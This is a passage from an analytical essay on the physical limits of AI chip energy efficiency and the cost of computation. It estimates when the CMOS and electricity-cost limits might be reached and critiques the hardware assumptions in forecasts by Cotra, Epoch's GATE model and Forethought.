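Larger instructions also provide a mostly one-time gain. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes energy, and early GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that became standard for AI) did this for every few operations. NVIDIA's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, process a four-by-four block of numbers at a time, which spreads this overhead over many multiplications. Once the overhead is a small share of total energy use, spreading it further saves little.

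More specialised designs could still improve efficiency. NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons* describes a research chip that did nearly 10^14 operations per joule on a language model, using 4-bit arithmetic. That is about five times Rubin's rated efficiency and one forty-seventh of Epoch's limit. A test chip can leave out much of what a commercial product needs, so the comparison with Rubin overstates its advantage.

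Smaller transistors gave only a threefold gain in 12 years, and the 2022 industry roadmap, quoted in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, projected that transistor shrinking would level off around 2028. Gains of 40% a year therefore look optimistic for the 2030s. Designers would have to get most of that improvement from changes to memory, wiring, voltage and circuit layout.

### Dating the CMOS limit

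The number of years to reach a limit is ln(headroom) / ln(1 + annual growth). The table shows this number, counted from 2023, for Epoch's central estimate and the two ends of its range.

| Headroom over the H100 | 40% a year | 34% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50× | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| 207× | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| 1,000× | 20.5 | 23.6 | 26.9 |

On the central estimate, the headroom would run out between 2039 and 2044. If that estimate were off by a factor of five, the date would move by less than five years, because 40% annual growth compounds to a factor of five in that time. Even across the 95% range of 8 to 5,000 times, the headroom would last only 6 to 25 years at that rate.

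If the headroom estimates are right, growth at each rate must end by the date given. It could slow much earlier, and in FP16 it already has. Three years of growth at 40% a year would have cut the FP16 headroom from 207 to 75 by 2026, but Rubin's is still 130. Rubin's FP4 headroom of 240 would last 16 years at 40% a year, until 2042, with no further gains from shorter formats.

Forethought estimated that 2025 chips were 6.5 orders of magnitude short of the Landauer limit. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take 44 years, until around 2070. Ordinary CMOS would have stopped improving about three decades earlier.

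### What a dollar of hardware buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still uses this figure.

Most of the growth came in one jump. Until mid-2024, price-performance rose by only 6% a year, while buyers were spending most of their money on H100s and similar chips. Epoch estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so buyers saved little by waiting. As spending shifted to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, price-performance roughly doubled within a year.

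A three-year record with only one change of hardware generation is a weak basis for a forecast into the 2040s, and two longer records show slower growth. Epoch AI found in an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found growth of 36% a year for whole machines in 16-bit arithmetic. However, NVIDIA's 2025 GB300 delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, which also works out to 49% a year.

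Epoch's measure multiplies operations per second by the length of each number in bits. A chip that doubles its speed by halving that length therefore shows no improvement, so shorter formats account for much less of the 49% than of the gains in operations per joule. The price covers only the processor card or module, not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity. The speeds come from specification sheets.

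The price also includes the seller's profit, which has no physical limit. For NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, Epoch uses what customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e does 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the GB300. Part of the difference is NVIDIA's margin and part may be design, but the data do not show how much each contributes.

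If competition reduced NVIDIA's margin, computation would get cheaper without any change in the chips. But this gain can happen only once. Even if the whole factor of 2.5 were margin, removing it would equal only a little over two years of growth at 49% a year.

### When electricity sets the price

The cost of an operation has two main parts:

cost per FLOP = (chip price / FLOP done over the chip's life) + (price of a joule / FLOP per joule)

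Ho and colleagues considered an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023. Running at 700 watts for five years, it uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3,000 at 10 cents each. At full speed, it does 1.6 × 10^23 FP16 operations in that time. That is 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar of hardware and 5 × 10^19 per dollar of electricity.

At Epoch's limit, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10^22 FP16 FLOP. Unless power became cheaper, even a free conventional chip could not do more computation per dollar. If hardware price-performance grew 49% a year, it would reach the same level after 19 years, in 2042. Hardware as fast as an H100 would then cost about $15, and five years of electricity to run it would cost about the same. After that, cheaper hardware could at most halve the total cost.

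That date depends mostly on the growth rate. Using the ends of Epoch's 90% interval for that rate gives 15 and 25 years. If energy efficiency doubled only every 2.7 years while price-performance kept growing at 49% a year, electricity would become the larger cost after 16 years, before chips reached the CMOS limit.

Electricity costs have already begun to rise relative to hardware prices. Epoch's data imply a price of roughly $42,000 for a GB300, whose Blackwell Ultra processor is rated at 1,400 watts. Five years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $6,100, or 15% of that price, compared with 10% for the H100. Ho and colleagues add that the cost of power was becoming comparable to the cost of making one more chip, excluding the seller's markup.

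These bills cover only the processors. Epoch AI estimates that a site full of NVIDIA's GB200 systems draws 2.44 watts at peak for every watt its GPUs draw, because of the rest of the servers, the network, cooling and power losses. Applying that ratio to the H100 raises its electricity bill to about $7,500, a quarter of its price. It also lowers the floor to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per dollar and makes the crossing about two years earlier. But a fair comparison would also add the cost of the servers and the building to the hardware side, which would delay the crossing.

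Raising the power price from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour brings the crossing forward by only 1.7 years. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average US price at 15 to 20 cents between 2000 and 2024, adjusted for inflation. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Ostrovsky still judged energy costs small relative to hardware costs, which fits the figures above.

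### How earlier predictions fared

In the early 2000s the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected that leakage would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Leakage had grown from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. But Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement that put leakage at less than 2% of processor energy. Engineers had found ways to contain it, although leakage is one reason they stopped lowering the voltage when they did.

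Michael Frank, now at Vaire, estimated in 2005 that the technology of the time could reach at most about 10^10 operations per joule in 64-bit arithmetic. If energy scales with the square of precision, the H100's FP16 efficiency is equivalent to about 9 × 10^10 of these operations per joule, nine times Frank's limit. His estimate covered only 2005 technology, so the H100's efficiency does not refute it. As Ho and colleagues point out, he also gave no range of uncertainty, so there is no clear way to judge the estimate's accuracy.

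One forecast based on Landauer's principle contains an arithmetic error. In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016) predicted that processors would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. For the early date, they took a four-processor server that did 7.4 × 10^15 computations per kilowatt-hour and assumed that each computation erased one bit in each of 4.3 billion transistors. That gives 3.2 × 10^25 erasures per kilowatt-hour, which they placed three orders of magnitude below the limit, a gap that would close in under 18 years.

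Their own figure for the Landauer bound allows 1.3 × 10^27 erasures per kilowatt-hour, which is only 40 times as many. At their growth rate, that gap would have closed by about 2024. For the late date, they assumed a computation that erases 64 bits and gave 59 years, but their inputs give 49.

The larger mistake was assuming that each transistor erases a bit in every computation. The server did about 430 computations per clock cycle, and a transistor could not erase that many bits in one cycle. Allowing one erasure per transistor per cycle, across all four processors, makes the gap about 4,600-fold. Closing it would take 19 years at a doubling time of 1.57 years and 33 years at 2.7. The conclusion of Demaine and colleagues was therefore more reasonable than their published calculation, but efficiency had already stopped doubling at the rate they extrapolated.

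Veedrac argued in 2021 that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers could stack circuits in layers. The forecast has no deadline, so it is too early to say whether it is right.

In *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 forecast for Epoch, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, they explained nearly all the growth in speed by transistor size and the number of cores, which work in parallel. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers could then add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, until that also reached a limit. Their median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. They predicted that speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32.

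That window has not yet begun, but the forecast is a poor guide to AI computing because it left out tensor cores and considered only FP32. Those omissions excluded the two largest sources of speed in NVIDIA's breakdown. The H100 had already reached 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 in the year of the forecast, and Rubin reaches 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s in FP4.

The forecast also miscalculates FLOP per dollar. It gives 10^22 to 10^23 for chips at the limit, assuming constant prices and three years of use. Three years is about 10^8 seconds, so a chip doing 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s completes 10^22 to 10^23 operations in that time. Epoch AI therefore reported FLOP per chip without dividing by the price. A footnote to the figure discusses only whether owners might keep chips for longer. At $10,000 a chip, the correct range is 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar of hardware. The printed range is close to the electricity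 floor of 10^22 FP16 FLOP per dollar only by coincidence.

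## What do these limits imply for forecasts of AI computing power?

Limits on chip efficiency have little effect on AI forecasts for the next decade. Current chips are still at least a hundred times less efficient than the CMOS limit, by Epoch's central estimate, and algorithms, spending and power supply have recently mattered more than hardware prices. Efficiency limits matter more to forecasts that run to 2050 and beyond, and several of those forecasts include such a limit.

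### Cotra's cap on price-performance

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used analogies with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation this would take, then projected how algorithms, hardware prices and spending would change. Her median date was 2050.

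She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that the price of computation would then halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10^24 FLOP. In its summary of her report, Epoch AI describes this as levelling off after six orders of magnitude.

The cost of electricity alone would keep conventional chips below that cap. At Epoch's central estimate of the energy-efficiency limit and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity powers about 10^22 FLOP in FP16 or 1.7 × 10^23 in FP4. The cap is about 100 times too high in FP16 and six times too high in FP4, even if the chips are free.

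To reach the cap in FP4 (4-bit arithmetic), the price of electricity would have to fall to 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or chips would have to do six times better than Epoch's central estimate. An error of that size is only a little over one standard deviation, so reaching the cap is possible. In FP16, electricity would have to fall to a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or Epoch's estimate would have to be too low by nearly three standard deviations.

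The other way to reach the cap is to replace conventional chips with other technologies. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra had in mind optical, reversible and quantum computing, and three-dimensional circuits. Landauer's principle would not prevent this, because even if every gate in a 24-bit multiplication erases a bit, the physical bound allows about 4 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar of electricity.

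The excess affects only the later part of Cotra's forecast. At her rate, price-performance passes 10^22 FLOP per dollar around 2061 and reaches the cap around 2078. In 2022 she raised her starting figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than the rental price and developers used more of their chips' capacity. This moves the two dates up to about 2053 and 2070. She also moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040, well before both dates.

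The cap matters for the more demanding versions of Cotra's forecast. She assumed that spending on one training run would not exceed 1% of the largest economy's output. For the United States today, that is roughly $300 billion, which would buy 3 × 10^35 FLOP at her cap but only 3 × 10^33 FP16 FLOP at the electricity floor. Her three estimates based on brain-sized neural networks centred on 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP, depending on how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Without better algorithms, $300 billion would buy enough computation for the middle estimate at the cap but not at the floor.

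Cotra considered her hardware forecast the one most likely to be "knowably mistaken", and trusted it only to about 2040. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave answers that imply prices halve every 4.1 years. At that rate, prices would not reach the FP16 electricity floor until about 2080. Putting their answers on prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model cut the chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050 from 46% to 20%. The largest cause of the drop was that they expected spending to grow more slowly.

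### A year of the world's energy

Ho and colleagues used their limit to ask how large a training run could get before its energy use became intolerable. They multiplied the FP16 limit by the energy the whole world used in 2021:

2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J × 5 × 10^20 J = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

They round this to 10^35, about 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, and conclude that energy efficiency alone leaves room for much larger training runs. They call the result an upper bound, but it uses their central estimate of efficiency. Moving that estimate one standard deviation either way gives a range of 3 × 10^34 to 7 × 10^35.

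The calculation makes generous assumptions about everything except the chip. It assumes that one training run uses all the world's primary energy for a year, including the fuel in cars and furnaces, and that all of it reaches the processors as electricity. If servers, networks and cooling took the same share of energy as in today's data centres, the total computation would fall to about 6 × 10^34. The run would draw 16 terawatts, enough for 23 billion processors with the power draw of an H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $14 trillion. Cotra's spending limit of 1% of US output would cover about a fiftieth of that, even if none of the money went on chips.

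### GATE's gradual slowdown

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI automates work, slows hardware progress gradually instead of stopping it at a cap. H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can do. Its growth rate is

g × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

where g is the growth that research spending would produce without any limit, H_0 is the starting value and H_max is the maximum. The fraction starts at 1. It falls to a half once hardware has covered half the orders of magnitude to the limit, and to zero at the limit itself.

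The default H_0 is 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar, based on an H100 that does 10^15 operations per second and costs $40,000. The modellers derived the default H_max of 10^23 from Epoch's limit of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J. They assumed that electricity prices would fall to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, rounded the result to 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which is the same as Cotra's cap, and spread those operations over ten years of use.

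*GATE*'s default starting value is for 16-bit arithmetic and its default maximum is for 4-bit arithmetic, so one of the five orders of magnitude between them comes from the change of format. Another comes from cheaper power. With 16-bit arithmetic throughout and power at 10 cents, the maximum would be 10^21, the bottom of the range users can choose. According to the documentation, other bottlenecks could also stop progress before chips and power prices both reach their best values.

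Changing the limit has little effect at first. The table shows solutions to the equation with g held at *GATE*'s starting value of 27.5% a year. Unlike the full model, it doesn't account for changes in research spending over time or for each gain making the next one harder.

| H_max (FLOP per year per dollar) | Gain after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 10× | 44× | 120× |
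| 10^23 (default) | 12× | 79× | 360× |
| 10^25 | 13× | 110× | 640× |
| No limit | 16× | 240× | 3,800× |

In *GATE*, raising the maximum 10,000-fold makes hardware only 30% better after ten years and 2.4 times better after twenty. Removing the limit has a larger effect, because the formula slows growth from the start, however distant the maximum is. The physics doesn't require this early slowdown, so chips could follow their old trend until shortly before the limit and then stop improving. In that case, *GATE* would underestimate progress in the first decades.

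*GATE* also limits the world's total computation through the heat it releases. If Q is the computation that the installed hardware could do in a year, the usable amount is

Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

so it can never exceed C_L, which is 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year by default. That figure multiplies Epoch's 4-bit limit by 1% of the heat the Earth radiates in a year, about a hundred times the energy that people use now. The model starts with about 10^28 FLOP per year available for running AI. This would have to grow 200-million-fold before the heat limit removed even 1% of it. At the lowest value users can choose, 8.6 × 10^34, it would still have to grow 86,000-fold.

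### Forethought's orders of magnitude

Forethought asked how far AI could progress if AI systems took over the research and built the chips. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It estimates room for about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 2 from chip technology within the present paradigm (or 6 if chips reach the Landauer bound), and 5 from making more chips and powering them with sunlight that reaches the Earth. With chips at the Landauer bound, the total is 23 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another 9.

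The two chip figures use different number formats. The figure of 2 orders of magnitude comes from Epoch's 200-fold headroom for an H100 in FP16. The figure of 6 is the gap between 10^13 FLOP/J, which matches a 2025 chip running FP4, and a Landauer limit for 8-bit numbers. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout, and starting from NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, gives about 2.5 orders of magnitude to the CMOS limit and 6.9 to Forethought's version of the Landauer limit. Mixing formats therefore introduces an error of about half an order of magnitude, which is small for a rough note that rounds to whole orders of magnitude.

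The software figure is far less certain. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, against 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, which leaves room for 5 orders of magnitude of improvement if a computation is equally useful in each. It added another 4 to 10 because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is a blind search. The midpoint of the resulting range is 12. *GATE* considers similar comparisons but sets its default at 4 orders of magnitude in one place and 5 in another, and lets users go as high as 8. The disagreement about software is thus larger than the gap between today's chips and the Landauer bound.

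### How much hardware has mattered so far

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's forecast with recent data, using John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model. Cotra came close on spending and on how fast hardware prices would fall. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Physical computation also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold a year in the forecast.

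Her starting price was less accurate than her trend. An H100 that runs half the time for five years does about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar of hardware, six times her 2020 forecast for 2025. But six months of algorithmic progress at the measured rate increases effective compute more than a year of the 49% annual growth in price-performance that Epoch found for 2023 to 2025. Even if hardware prices had not fallen, effective compute would have grown more than sevenfold a year.

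Alexander traces the error on algorithms to one study of image recognition. Cotra took a halving time of 16 months from that study and then lengthened it, but later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also objected that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. Alexander replies that this assumption mattered little, because AI now seems likely to match people before Moore's law breaks down. When Crox put recent data into the later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. On present trends, chips would reach the CMOS limit about a decade after that.

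Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, in a post that also gives the company's training data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some of them set new records. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is nine orders of magnitude below the bound that Ho and colleagues calculated.

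Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would be trained on 10^29 FLOP. If models trained on 10^26 FLOP, three orders of magnitude less, are already as capable as Forethought expected GPT-6 to be, then about 3 of the 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement from software have been used up. The remaining 9 would still be far more than conventional chips can offer.

### Power, chip production and spending

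Power supply will limit training runs before the CMOS limit does. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a network of data centres could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts by 2030, enough for training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The largest of these runs would still be about 70,000 times smaller than the bound calculated from a year of the world's energy.

AI's power use cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3 times a year, while chips gain about 40% a year in energy efficiency. In just under ten years, a 1-gigawatt site growing at that rate would need all the electricity the world now generates. Forethought's estimate that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of world electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold,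 is already out of date. Epoch now puts AI's draw at tens of gigawatts, which is closer to 1%, so the same ceiling of 10 to 30% leaves room for only a 10- to 30-fold increase.

Chip factories also take time to build. *GATE* cites a survey of 635 construction projects in which a chip factory took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, so its model makes rapid expansion expensive. With the default settings, adding as much computation in a year as already exists costs ten times the normal price per unit. This restricts growth in the model from the start, whereas the heat limit is many orders of magnitude away.

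Spending also has a limit. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year in Crox's data, and cheaper hardware explains only a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. Most of the rest came from larger budgets, and some came from longer training runs. If the cost of a training run started at $1 billion and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 1% of US output in a little over six years.

### When budgets stop growing

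Once spending levels off, hardware improvements matter much more, because a fixed budget buys more computation only if computation gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues warn that training runs beyond some scale could become infeasible if FLOP per dollar stops improving.

If budgets and the length of training runs stayed constant, physical computation would grow only as fast as price-performance, or about 33 to 49% a year. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow four- to fivefold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Once electricity set the price of computation, which could happen in the early 2040s, effective compute would grow only as fast as algorithms improved. An owner limited by power rather than money would face a similar slowdown, because computation at a fixed power can grow only as fast as energy efficiency.

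A dollar spent on an H100 and its electricity buys about 4.5 × 10^18 FP16 FLOP at full speed. Conventional hardware could eventually provide at most about 2,000 times as much computation per dollar. Algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would give the same gain in seven years.

That comparison assumes that algorithms could keep improving at the same rate without more computation, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and more in large ones. If training runs stopped growing, part of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small, because AI companies seem to measure progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. He wants the companies to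 publish data that would settle the question.

Small-scale experiments show slower progress, which fits the idea that the rate depends on scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it another 3.7 times as efficient. Together, those gains equal an improvement of about 1.9 times a year, well below the threefold rate in Crox's data. The gap could also arise because the leading companies keep their best methods secret and because the tests used fairly easy questions.

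Research on algorithms also uses computation, because developers must test their ideas. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on hardware could therefore slow progress on algorithms too, but only if developers have not reached their goals for AI by the time budgets and power supplies stop growing.
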